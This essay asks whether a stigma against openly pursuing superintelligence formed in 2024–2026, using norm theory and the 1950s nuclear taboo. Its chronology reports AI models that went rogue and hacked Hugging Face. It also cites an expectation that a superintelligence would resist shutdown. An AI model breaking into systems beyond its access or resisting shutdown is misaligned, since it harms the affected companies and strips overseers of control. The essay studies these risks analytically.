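# The open pursuit of superintelligence, 2024–2026, and whether a stigma against it is forming

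## Superintelligence, stigma and how international norms form

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody has built it yet. Between 2024 and 2026, companies named it as their goal, investors put large sums into the attempt, and US president Donald Trump adopted the word for AI as a whole. Over the same period, polls found wide public unease, and two members of Congress unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. It is still unclear whether pursuing it is becoming shameful, as the use of nuclear weapons did after 1945, or an ordinary business aim. Answering that question requires some vocabulary from the study of international politics, where scholars have long asked how a practice comes to be seen as shameful.

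### What superintelligence means, and what a norm might forbid

Definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how much more capable than humans a system must be. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be well beyond that level, "perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice".

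Two prominent uses of the word are looser. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's summary of their 2026 bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban would therefore cover a machine that only equalled people, which most writers would call AGI. Reporters tended to drop "match". Both Roll Call, in *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described the target as AI that exceeds human cognition. Trump's usage is looser still and covers even the chatbot on a phone. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that AI would now be called "super intelligence", because the word artificial "makes it sound fake".

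A norm against superintelligence could forbid any of four acts: declaring it as a goal, trying to build it, building it, or deploying it. A firm can try to build superintelligence without declaring that goal, by describing the same research as work on better assistants. It can also declare the goal to impress investors without seriously pursuing it.

Existing proposals would restrict work on superintelligence but not declarations of intent to build it. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition launched in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, calls for a prohibition on development, which covers both trying to build superintelligence and building it. Sanders and Casar would forbid anyone to develop or deploy such a system, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*,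 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop the work much earlier. They reason that nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce something dangerous, so they would ban every new run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit some 2025 models had already exceeded. Authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

None of these schemes would penalize a company for announcing that it aims to build superintelligence. Stigma can attach to an announcement even if the law does not punish it, and the announcement is also the act that outsiders can most easily see.

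### Norm, stigma, taboo and prudence

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Excuses for breaking a norm are good evidence that it exists, since people do not make excuses for conduct that nobody minds. Someone who jumps a bus queue, for example, usually gives a reason, such as a sick child. Finnemore and Sikkink read American policy on land mines in the same way. The United States went on using mines in South Korea, but its officials felt they had to explain why, and in doing so they acknowledged the emerging norm against mines.

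Stigma is disgrace that attaches to an act or an actor and lowers the standing of anyone linked with it. Suppose a man leaves prison after serving time for fraud. Neighbours stop inviting him, employers throw away his applications, and his brother's accountancy firm loses clients. The disgrace stays with him even though he no longer defrauds anyone, and it has spread to his brother, who did nothing wrong.

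A taboo rules an act out before anyone weighs its costs and benefits. When a family's dog dies, for example, nobody calculates how much money they would save by eating it, and anyone who did so aloud would shock the others. By this standard, the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for something less than a taboo, because it would allow the prohibition to be lifted once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in.

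Prudence differs from all of these because it lasts only as long as the danger to oneself. People keep off thin ice because it might break. They may think someone who walks on it is foolish, but they don't think he is wicked, and once the ice is thick everybody crosses. With superintelligence, prudence is hard to tell apart from moral disapproval, because critics warn that it could kill its makers along with everyone else. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) is a game-theoretic study of whether self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium. If governments stopped out of self-interest alone, superintelligence would go unbuilt even if no norm had formed.

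### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the career of a norm into emergence, cascade and internalisation, with a tipping point between emergence and cascade.

The emergence of a norm depends on norm entrepreneurs, the people or groups who campaign for it. Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross after witnessing the battle of Solferino in 1859. He and his colleagues had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war and treat them as neutrals. Much of a norm entrepreneur's work is choosing what to call things. Opponents of female genital mutilation made little headway while the practice was called "female circumcision", which invited comparison with a procedure that many societies accept for boys. Campaigners also need an organisation to work from. Some deliberately break existing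 standards, as the suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences and smashed government windows.

A norm tips when a critical mass of states has adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest, tentatively, that this rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted the norm, and they concede that scholars have no theory of why norms tip or when to expect it. It took more than eighty years, from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 until 1930, for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years. The ban on land mines spread much faster. By May 1997, 60 states supported it, and 124 had joined the treaty by the end of that year.

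Which states adopt the norm also matters. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. France and Britain, both producers of land mines, came to support a ban on them in mid-1997 and probably helped to set off the cascade. The norm spread even though the United States stayed out. A ban on superintelligence could not succeed with as many states outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up after around six months of an American pause, so they build their treaty around both countries.

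In a cascade, governments adopt the norm even where nobody at home is pressing them to, because they want legitimacy and acceptance, and their leaders want to be well regarded. Other states and campaigning networks praise governments that adopt it and criticise those that don't. At the internalisation stage, people stop arguing about the norm, as most have about whether women should vote. Such a norm is powerful but hard to notice, because no one bothers to defend it.

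Many norms never reach a critical mass. The temperance movement against alcohol failed to, even though it shared many organisers with the suffrage movement. Finnemore and Sikkink report one explanation from Sikkink's work with Margaret Keck, which is that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially where the chain from cause to injury is short. On that account, campaigners against superintelligence start at a disadvantage, because the bodily harm they fear lies in the future and experts dispute nearly every link between a training run and a death.

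The theory is also limited here because it describes how states adopt norms, whereas companies do most of the work towards superintelligence. Finnemore and Sikkink briefly mention that environmental activists have sometimes gone directly to companies, as they did with McDonald's over its clamshell sandwich boxes.

### Stigma, and three ways to answer it

The life cycle mostly describes how approval spreads. Studies of people who fall outside a norm usually start with the sociologist Erving Goffman, who wrote about stigma in the 1960s. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applied his account to states. Goffman used "stigma" for an attribute that is deeply discrediting because it clashes with what others expect of such a person. Any attribute or behaviour can become a stigma if an audience, whom Goffman called the "normals", treats the person who has it as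 a different sort of being. What counts as normal also changes over time. Divorce, for example, once carried a heavy stigma in Western societies and now carries little.

Adler-Nissen takes from later sociologists a list of what stigma involves: labelling, stereotyping, separation of "us" from "them", and loss of status with discrimination. The Corruption Perceptions Index labels countries by ranking how corrupt they seem, and it influences who receives development aid, but in her view full stigma also requires loss of standing. By this test, a poll in which most people call superintelligence dangerous is evidence of a label at most. Better evidence would be an engineer at a company pursuing superintelligence who hides her employer's name at dinner, or a pension fund that sells its shares in such a company because members are ashamed to own them.

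Goffman thought the stigmatised had two options, and Adler-Nissen adds a third. A state may accept the stigma, reject it or turn it into a source of pride. West Germany, and later reunified Germany, accepted it. German leaders put up Holocaust memorials, gave up the Deutschmark for the euro and for decades kept their forces at home, and by 1999 Germany could join NATO's operation in Kosovo as a nearly normal ally. Austria, her example of rejection, agreed that the category was shameful but denied belonging to it. Cuba took pride in its exclusion. Acceptance strengthens the norm, rejection casts doubt on whether the accusers are any better than the accused, and pride splits international society into camps with rival ideas of what is normal.

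Companies could respond in the same ways. A laboratory that dropped the goal and apologised for having held it would be accepting the stigma. A chief executive who agreed that reckless pursuit is disgraceful, but described the firm's own pursuit as careful, would be rejecting it. A company that responded with pride might advertise for recruits brave enough to build superintelligence. Adler-Nissen expects the choice to depend on how widely the underlying norm is shared and on resources, since very powerful states may feel able to ignore shaming. Very rich companies may feel the same. She also observes that a successful show of pride can make the accuser look like the offender. Counter-stigma here means disgrace aimed at those who call for restraint, as with the label "doomer".

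### The nuclear taboo

Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on the first use of nuclear weapons. The taboo includes a belief that such use is wrong, not just the fact that no one has used them since 1945. It does not cover possession, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep their weapons pending disarmament. American leaders in the 1950s expected the bomb to become an ordinary weapon, while a grassroots movement, the UN and states without the bomb opposed treating it as one. Realists, who explain state behaviour by power and interest, attribute non-use mostly to prudence. Tannenwald replies that the taboo developed partly against the wishes of the United States, which interest alone does not explain well. This history appeals to writers on AI because it suggests that campaigners can stigmatise a technology over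 its owners' objections. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, cites the nuclear taboo as a reason to build global frameworks that morally discourage dangerous AI. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, drew on his years of work on nuclear risk to argue for prohibition in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons for AI from the nuclear record and found that much of their value does not depend on a close likeness, because the comparison also supplies concepts and warnings and makes ambitious proposals respectable. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI has uses across the whole economy, is developed by private firms and is hard for outsiders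 to detect. A taboo on use alone would also come too late if, as Browne expects, a superintelligence resisted being shut down.

### Chronology, June 2024 to December 2026

- June 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publishes *Situational Awareness*, with a chapter headed "The free world must prevail".
- November 2024. A US congressional commission on China recommends a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount.
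- Autumn 2025. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, announces a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.
- 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute releases its statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Steve Bannon among the signatories.
- November 2025. Scher and colleagues publish their draft treaty.
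- 21 July 2026. OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*.
- 10 August 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta calls for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".
- 22 September 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asks for more oversight of AI, with a new UN scientific brief on the Hugging Face incident to hand. Within the hour Trump rejects any "globalist scheme" of control, according to Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*.
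- 23 September 2026. Sanders and Casar unveil their bill. Several employees of AI companies endorse it, Cappelletti reports, though it faces long odds in a Republican Congress. Technology chief executives urge the UN to act on the same day, as Barrett (2026) noted in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.
- Early December 2026. Heads of leading laboratories are asking for limits on advanced AI.

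## Three readings: stigma is forming, is being headed off, or is not forming

These events fit three readings. A stigma against pursuing superintelligence may be starting to form. Companies and governments may have sensed disapproval and be acting to keep it from becoming a stigma. Or no stigma is forming, and if the work slows, it will be because of cost, fear or rivalry.

### Stigma is forming

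Geoffrey Miller, an American evolutionary psychologist, has argued that moral disgust could halt work on AGI. In May 2023 he pointed out that most forecasts of AGI were based on how hard the technical problems were and on the assumption that money and talent would keep coming. Miller thought both could stop. He argued that people tend to treat harmful things as evil, and that shunning those involved is an old and effective way to limit the harm. He expected AI to provoke that reaction by taking jobs from professionals with the education and time to organise, by supplying new kinds of pornography, and by helping people commit violence from a distance.

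The backlash would then cut laboratories off from staff, investors and services. Miller doubts that AI researchers, who are used to admiration, would put up with being treated as villains when they could find well-paid work in computer games or cybersecurity. Many investors already avoid tobacco and weapons, and might avoid AI as well. Disgust also spreads by contact, so a small laboratory could taint the large corporation that owns it, until a falling share price forced the corporation to sell or close the laboratory. Banks, lawyers and caterers might refuse to serve the laboratory, and landlords might not rent to its staff.

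In Miller's view, governments can ban a practice far more easily once people find it shameful. Public horror at mustard gas in the First World War helped bring about bans on chemical weapons, and disgust at human cloning in the 1990s helped bring about bans on cloning. Conversely, as American disapproval of cannabis faded from the 1960s, many states legalised it. A ban on superintelligence would also need police and soldiers to use force against people with strong reasons to keep building it. Miller believes the police and soldiers would refuse unless they already thought the ban righteous, so he sees no prospect of enforcing a ban without stigma. Stigma would also help detect secret projects, because friends and colleagues would report them as they might report human trafficking.

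His examples don't fully support that conclusion. Police enforce parking rules and building codes that stir no moral feeling. But a ban on superintelligence would face rich and determined opponents, which those rules rarely do.

One of Miller's critics warned that campaigners could call AI builders evil too early. Disapproval seems to deter meat-eaters where most people are already vegetarian, as in parts of India. Where few people are vegetarian, an activist who calls meat-eaters evil makes onlookers choose who the bad person is, and many will decide it is the activist. The critic added that the public takes its cue about AI risk from leading AI scientists, whom such a campaign would insult, and suggested blaming chief executives instead. Miller replied that campaigners are not a small minority. He thinks most people already worry about AI but don't know that most others do, and that they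 have to learn this before they can shame anyone.

A backlash could also focus on the wrong danger. Another critic expected most of the anger to come from the misuse of ordinary AI products, which is not the worst danger. Parents furious about deepfake pornography might win a law against deepfakes that does not restrict the largest training runs.

Campaigners have tried to narrow what people disapprove of. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes to stop only AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. He calls systems without the full combination "Tool AI" and thinks they could still transform medicine and science. People could then condemn superintelligence while still using a translation program. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, says that overwhelming majorities already want slower development and do not want machines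 that replace them. He thinks the political and social will to act is missing, and he expects it to come, if it comes in time, from people realising what companies are really doing. On his account, disapproval is already widespread but is not yet an enforced norm.

The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for this hope. According to Tannenwald, the bomb carried no particular stigma in 1945, when about 86 percent of Americans surveyed approved of its use on Japan. She traces the later taboo to several concurrent processes. Campaigners put pressure on their governments. States attacked the legitimacy of weapons that gave their rivals an advantage. The Soviet Union, for example, backed a 1950 petition against the bomb that 500 million people signed. Some leaders held back out of conscience, or because they doubted the bomb's military value. And as the years passed, not using the bomb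 changed from a habit into an obligation.

The movement also led people to see the bomb less as a very large explosive and more as a poison. By 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of weapons tests, in animal bones and milk products, and peace groups helped to spread the news of what fallout does to health. In the mid-1950s, American polls began to shift towards majority support for never using the bomb first, well before most leaders considered the idea. The UN General Assembly kept passing resolutions for a ban on its use, despite opposition from the United States and its NATO allies.

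Browne hopes for something similar. Writing for RUSI, he urges Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to support a global ban. He thinks every government could agree to this in principle, because none would benefit from a machine that nobody can control. But fallout was already contaminating milk when the movement against nuclear testing grew, while superintelligence has not yet harmed anyone.

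If a stigma is forming, companies pursuing superintelligence should start to drop the goal or explain why their own case is an exception. Some researchers would leave, and others would want more money to stay. Governments without advanced AI of their own would back a ban against the wishes of those that have it. These changes should accumulate, because each person or country that joins in makes it more awkward for the next to refuse.

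### Stigma is being headed off

Campaigns for new norms sometimes fail because their opponents are effective. Bloomfield (2015), in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, complained that scholars had mostly studied successful campaigns and neglected the opponents, whom he called norm antipreneurs. Norm antipreneurs only have to prevent a change, and they have an advantage wherever law or institutions have entrenched the practice they defend.

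Actors can resist a new norm without flatly refusing it. Bloomfield places them on a spectrum from those who want to overturn a practice to those who refuse any change. Near the refusing end is the "creative resister", who may fend off a new norm by reworking an old one. Nearer the reforming end is the "competitor entrepreneur", who accepts that something must change but promotes a different rule. Suppose campaigners demand a ban on superintelligence and a chief executive responds with a plan for licences. The same plan could be an attempt to compete with the campaigners, if she believes the industry needs new rules, or to resist them, if she hopes it will leave everything as it is.

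Much of the contest is over what to call things. Bloomfield recounts how labour and human rights activists tried to establish global labour standards to protect vulnerable workers in poorer countries. Opponents, mostly from those countries, called the standards protectionism that the rich North wanted to impose on the South, and the campaign largely failed.

In *Contesting the heavens*, Bower and Lantis (2023) used the case of weapons in space to work out the methods of resistance in more detail. The UN General Assembly has had an arms race in space on its agenda since 1981, and nearly every state supports its yearly resolution on the subject. China and Russia drafted a treaty against placing weapons in space in 2008 and revised it in 2014. Despite the near-universal support for the resolution, formal negotiations never began, largely because the United States opposed them.

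Resisters, in this account, can use argument, procedure or action. They can deny that the problem exists, dispute technical details, question their opponents' motives, or stay vague so that nobody can build on what they say. They can keep talks in bodies that decide by consensus, where a single state can block a decision. They can also carry out the activity before anyone bans it, which makes a later ban harder, or offer small concessions that weaken larger demands. Bower and Lantis stress that a resister keeps taking part in the talks. A government that ignored the proposal would leave others free to shape the rule.

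Counterparts in AI are easy to imagine. A company could dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, or define it so loosely that nobody could tell whether the company was building it. It could offer voluntary safety tests to try to avoid a ban, or hurry to finish building it before a ban took effect. A government could insist that every state consent to any agreement.

Applying the theory to AI companies is still an inference. Bower and Lantis write about states, which can veto a treaty, while a company has to persuade a government to veto one. The theory also works best where existing practice is entrenched. The freedom to write and sell software is well entrenched, but the open pursuit of superintelligence is only a few years old.

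Browne writes in his article for RUSI that AI chief executives have acknowledged the risk of extinction many times, but now "prefer to cloud the issue in the hope of avoiding regulation". He gives no examples. In 2023, a commenter on Miller's argument went further, claiming that companies train chatbots to avoid slurs and obscenities mostly to prevent a crackdown on the industry. But companies have a simpler reason to do that, since such outputs drive customers away.

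Without some evidence of intent, this reading could explain almost anything. A company that stops talking about superintelligence could be taken as hiding its plans, and one that keeps talking but promises to be careful could be taken as soothing the public. Timing would help to settle the matter, since a change of wording soon after a wave of criticism suggests that the criticism prompted it. It would also help to know whether the company gave anything up, for example by delaying a profitable product, or only reworded its mission statement.

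Attempts to head off a stigma can also fail. In the 1950s the US government tried to reduce the "moral stigma" of nuclear weapons, but Tannenwald finds that the effort had clearly failed by the end of the decade. Both superpowers took part in disarmament talks for the sake of appearances, which helped spread the view that the bomb was illegitimate. American officials also drafted the language behind "weapons of mass destruction", the category that came to set nuclear weapons apart from ordinary arms. Similarly, the United States, Russia, China and India opposed the treaty against land mines, but Bloomfield notes that they now largely behave as it requires, especially by not selling mines. Resistance can therefore be a stage in the growth of a norm, and it may take years to tell whether the resistance has worked.

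A crisis can also overturn a practice that looked secure. Armies had looted conquered countries for centuries, and Napoleon's France did so on a large scale. After his defeat in 1815, the countries he had looted wanted their treasures back, and some wanted to plunder France in return. Britain argued that France should not be plundered, and it prevailed. Bloomfield uses this history, taken from the political scientist Wayne Sandholtz, to show that a rule can suddenly give way to its opposite. A serious AI accident might similarly end companies' freedom to pursue superintelligence.

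If builders are heading off a stigma, we would expect them to soften their language without cutting their spending, and to welcome talks and voluntary promises but oppose anything binding. We would also expect them to become more hostile to critics as those critics gain influence, since they have little reason to attack people nobody listens to.

### Stigma is not forming

Many industries prosper despite disapproval. One of Miller's critics cited pornography, gambling and drugs, and another added cybercrime. Customers hide their purchases but keep buying. On this view, only disgust as strong and universal as the disgust at incest would slow AI, because weaker disapproval would leave the work to people who don't mind being disliked. Miller answered that a handful of people can make a pornographic film with a few thousand dollars of equipment, whereas an AI laboratory needs a lot of capital,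 skilled staff and large computing facilities, all of which disapproval can affect. His critic pointed out that the websites that distribute pornography are large technology companies too.

This exchange is about whether stigma would slow the work, which is separate from whether stigma exists. Pornography is disreputable but profitable, and the pursuit of superintelligence could end up the same way, with engineers who avoid mentioning their jobs to their parents but keep doing them.

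AI's potential gains are also larger than those of any of these trades. Another critic likened it to a nuclear weapon that spits out gold until it grows too large. Each small improvement in a program that reads text brings in money, so a company has reason to make it whatever its competitors do. The chips have uses throughout the economy, and "doing AI" is much harder to define than cloning a person. Cloning never offered gains on that scale, so its abandonment may be a poor guide to what will happen with AI. Miller replied that the vast benefits of AGI are speculative, and that people who come to despise a technology stop believing in its benefits. His reply is stronger for superintelligence, which has not yet benefited anyone, than for the AI that people use every day. But the same laboratories, chips and research serve both, so it may be hard to condemn superintelligence while still paying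 for everyday AI.

One of Miller's critics expected at least one country to decide that it had to develop safe AGI for its national security. Miller answered in 2023 that the United States was the only significant contender, and that its companies could end the race by stopping on their own. That position is hard to defend if the nearest Chinese company is only months behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate.

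*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) centres on this rivalry. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a data company. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that are meant to trigger the pause. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would also suspect the other of carrying on in secret.

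Hendrycks and colleagues also do not expect the danger itself to stop anyone. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of ten percent or more of losing control of the AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. By comparison, when scientists worried before the first atomic test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

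Restraint would come from the threat of sabotage. If one country gets close to superintelligence, its rivals are in danger, because it could lose control of the system or use it to dominate them. They therefore have reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. They could begin by spying on it, then secretly corrupt its training data or bribe its staff, then attack its power and cooling systems with malware, and as a last resort bomb the data centre.

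The country under threat could do little to protect itself. An underground data centre can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal employees. Knowing this, each country would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

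This kind of restraint comes from prudence and does not require a stigma. Any of these governments might build superintelligence if it thought its rivals would not stop it. The scheme works only if rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one and believe each other's threats. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ask for inspections, a clear understanding of which attack might follow which provocation, and data centres built far from cities. They see the standoff as a way to gain time and do not mean it to last for decades.

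Deterrence does not rule out stigma in the long run. Tannenwald argues that the stalemate between the superpowers mattered only from the 1960s, after a tentative nuclear taboo had appeared. But she also holds that repeated non-use can become an obligation, whatever first caused it. If threats of sabotage kept anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, people might come to think that building it is wrong. The argument that no stigma will form is therefore stronger for the next few years than for the next few decades.

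If no stigma is forming, people can be expected to talk about superintelligence without embarrassment. Companies would announce it as a goal whenever that helped them raise money or recruit staff, and governments would talk about winning the race to build it. A company that gave up the goal would cite cost or technical difficulty, and nobody would expect it to apologize for having pursued it.

### What each reading predicts

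All three readings allow for widespread worry, so a poll that finds people afraid of superintelligence does little to distinguish them. Asking whether people would be ashamed to work for a company building it would be more informative. Softer language from these companies is also ambiguous, because they could be feeling the disapproval or managing it, and their spending is better evidence. An international declaration is weak evidence until it is clear who resisted it and whether it binds anyone.

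| | Forming | Being headed off | Not forming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company language | Companies drop the goal or make excuses for it | Companies keep the goal but rename or qualify it | Companies state the goal plainly when it suits them |
| Money | Some staff and investors leave, and others want extra pay or returns | Investment continues, with more spent on lobbying and publicity | Pay and investment follow expected profit |
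| Insults | Mostly aimed at builders | Mostly aimed at critics, and harsher as critics gain support | Few on either side |
| State speech | Officials excuse their own country's work as an exception | Officials promise safety or mock the fears, and oppose binding rules | Officials talk of winning and warn rivals off |
| Diplomacy | States without advanced AI push for a ban over builders' objections | Builders join the talks and keep the results voluntary | Rivals bargain over inspection and sabotage, if they bargain at all |
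| Polls | People increasingly condemn the builders themselves | Worry is wide but stays vague | Worry is wide but changes little of what people buy or how they vote |

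## What open talk of using nuclear weapons in the 1950s did and did not predict

American leaders in the 1950s spoke about using nuclear weapons as openly as company heads and Trump now speak of superintelligence, yet by Tannenwald's account a taboo on using the weapons had largely prevailed by the early 1960s. The case that no stigma against superintelligence is forming relies on today's open talk, and assumes that people who felt any shame would keep quiet. Historians can now read what the 1950s leaders told each other in private, so the decade is a good test of how much open talk reveals.

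### What the presidents said in public

In May 1950, President Harry Truman was ready to authorise using the atomic bomb again if necessary, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Truman Would Authorise Use Of Atomic Bomb Again If Necessary* (1950). But in July, a month into the Korean War, he told reporters that he was not considering it for Korea, according to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Truman And The Atom Bomb* (1950).

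By 30 November 1950, Chinese troops had forced much of the United Nations army in Korea to retreat. Truman promised that day to take whatever steps the military situation required, and a reporter asked whether that included the atomic bomb. The American Presidency Project's transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1950), records his reply: "There has always been active consideration of its use." In the same answer he called it "a terrible weapon" and said that he did not want to see it used and that it should not be used on innocent people, though people often cite the exchange as an example of casual nuclear talk. Later that day the White House clarified that having any weapon implies considering its use, but that only the president could authorise the use of this one and he had not done so.

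Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were bolder. Tannenwald recounts that Dulles told a press conference in December 1954 that American policy would gradually include "the use of atomic weapons as conventional weapons for tactical purposes". On 15 March 1955, during a crisis over Nationalist-held islands off the Chinese mainland, he indicated that the United States would probably use small atomic weapons in a general war in the Far East. According to *President Eisenhower's Rational For Using Nuclear Weapons* (2019), when a CBS correspondent asked Eisenhower about this the next day, he said he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. At another news conference, Time reported, he called the smaller weapons "an almost routine part of our equipment".

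Some politicians objected, including Senator Mike Mansfield, who attacked a "dangerous new doctrine" that might end in national suicide, according to a wire report (*Use of Atom Weapons*, Papers Past). But James Reston of the New York Times reported in April 1955 that every day more officials in Washington were coming to regard small atomic weapons as conventional (*Atomic War*, Papers Past). Anyone reading the newspapers that spring had good reason to expect nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons.

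### What they said in private

The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 131st Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records a meeting between Eisenhower and his senior defence advisers three weeks after he took office. Eisenhower suggested considering atomic weapons against Kaesong, a Korean town where Communist troops were gathering, protected by an arrangement made for armistice talks. Dulles raised "the moral problem". He complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and wanted to break down this "false distinction". General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unwise even to mention the idea to allies yet.

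Seven weeks later Eisenhower told advisers that using atomic weapons in Korea would be worth it if they brought a substantial victory. According to the *Memorandum of Discussion at a Special Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953), he and Dulles agreed completely that the "tabu" on these weapons would have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb given world opinion at the time.

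In October the NSC debated a new statement of basic policy. Eisenhower warned that "nothing would so upset the whole world as an announcement" of a decision to use the weapons, according to the *Memorandum of Discussion at the 165th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1953). The final text, NSC 162/2, committed the government to treating nuclear weapons in wartime "as available for use as other munitions". The next subparagraph directed that nobody make this policy public without further consideration by the council (National Security Council, 1953). Officials disagreed about what the policy meant. Walter Bedell Smith, Dulles's deputy, told Eisenhower in the *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President* (1953) that the State Department did not read it as a decision to use the weapons in every war. He wrote that using them in a limited war might widen the fighting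 or drive away America's allies.

Dulles had just returned from the Far East when the National Security Council met on 10 March 1955, six days before the remark about the bullet. He had come back convinced that only atomic weapons would work against many targets on the Chinese mainland, and that the United States might need them within a month or two. He feared that "we might wake up one day" and find that public opinion prevented their use. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 240th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), he calls for urgent steps to create "a better public climate" for using them. He added that he had already made the point in a speech at Eisenhower's suggestion.

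Eisenhower therefore compared nuclear weapons to bullets while his government was trying to change people's minds about them. He may not have planned the comparison, since he was answering a reporter's question. But his government would not have needed to educate the public if it had seen no stigma. Bold talk also served to frighten China and the Soviet Union. Tannenwald considers that explanation and finds "overwhelming" evidence that a primary purpose was to counter public revulsion at home and in allied countries.

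Eisenhower and Dulles did not share the emerging taboo. Their private discomfort was resentment of it as an obstacle, not guilt. At a meeting in spring 1953, the record of which the Office of the Historian has also published, Eisenhower thought atomic weapons might be cheaper "dollar-wise" than shelling the Communists' dugouts. His and Dulles's complaints are good evidence of a taboo because they wanted it gone and had no reason to exaggerate it in private. Private talk did not always show more unease than public talk. Winston Churchill and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had told an American general in confidence that they would approve atomic strikes from bases in their countries if war came.

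Some of the reluctance came from practical concerns rather than fear of disgrace. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* records that General Joseph Lawton Collins, the army's chief of staff, was "very skeptical" about using the weapons in Korea. His reasons were purely military. The enemy had dug in along a 150-mile front, and recent tests had shown that men in good trenches could survive close to an explosion. The allies' fear of becoming the battlefield in an atomic war was also ordinary prudence. The minutes therefore give the realists some support, but prudence alone would not have led Dulles to speak of a moral problem.

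### What the polls found

Ordinary Americans were less willing than their presidents to consider using nuclear weapons. In August 1950, while North Korean troops were still driving the Americans back, Gallup asked whether the United States should use the atomic bomb in Korea. Sixty percent said it should not and 12 percent had no opinion, which leaves 28 percent in favour. In 1951 Gallup asked whether UN forces should use the bomb "on enemy military targets in Korea". Gallup suggests that the emphasis on military targets may have affected the answers, so we can't tell from the two polls whether opinion changed.

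A few days after Truman's news conference of November 1950, interviewers asked about 1,500 adults an open question about what to do in Korea now that China had joined the war. Only 1 percent volunteered that the United States should not use the bomb, or should keep it as a last resort, according to *1950 Gallup Poll on Chinese Troops in Korea* (2006). Most people evidently had an opinion on the bomb when a question mentioned it, but it was not otherwise on their minds.

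Most Americans approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, but in October 1945 nearly 70 percent already believed that atomic weapons should never be used again, according to the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?*. This public feeling was not yet a taboo, but the presidents' statements gave no sign of it.

### When the talk changed

Tannenwald dates Dulles's campaign to make nuclear weapons ordinary from 1953 to about 1958. Dulles gave up in private before he did in public. In May 1957 he told the NSC that world opinion was not ready for the general use of nuclear weapons in local conflicts. If the United States used them, he said, the world would see it as "a ruthless military power, as was Germany earlier". But that October he still argued in Foreign Affairs that new designs could confine the destruction to chosen targets.

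Secret policy also lagged behind public opinion. *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, the 1956 version reproduced by Wellerstein (2020), still aimed to "integrate nuclear weapons with other weapons". In 1958 Eisenhower told Dulles that as much as two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed their course. That August he told advisers who were enthusiastic about new hydrogen bombs that world opinion was more powerful than the bombs. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing the same year.

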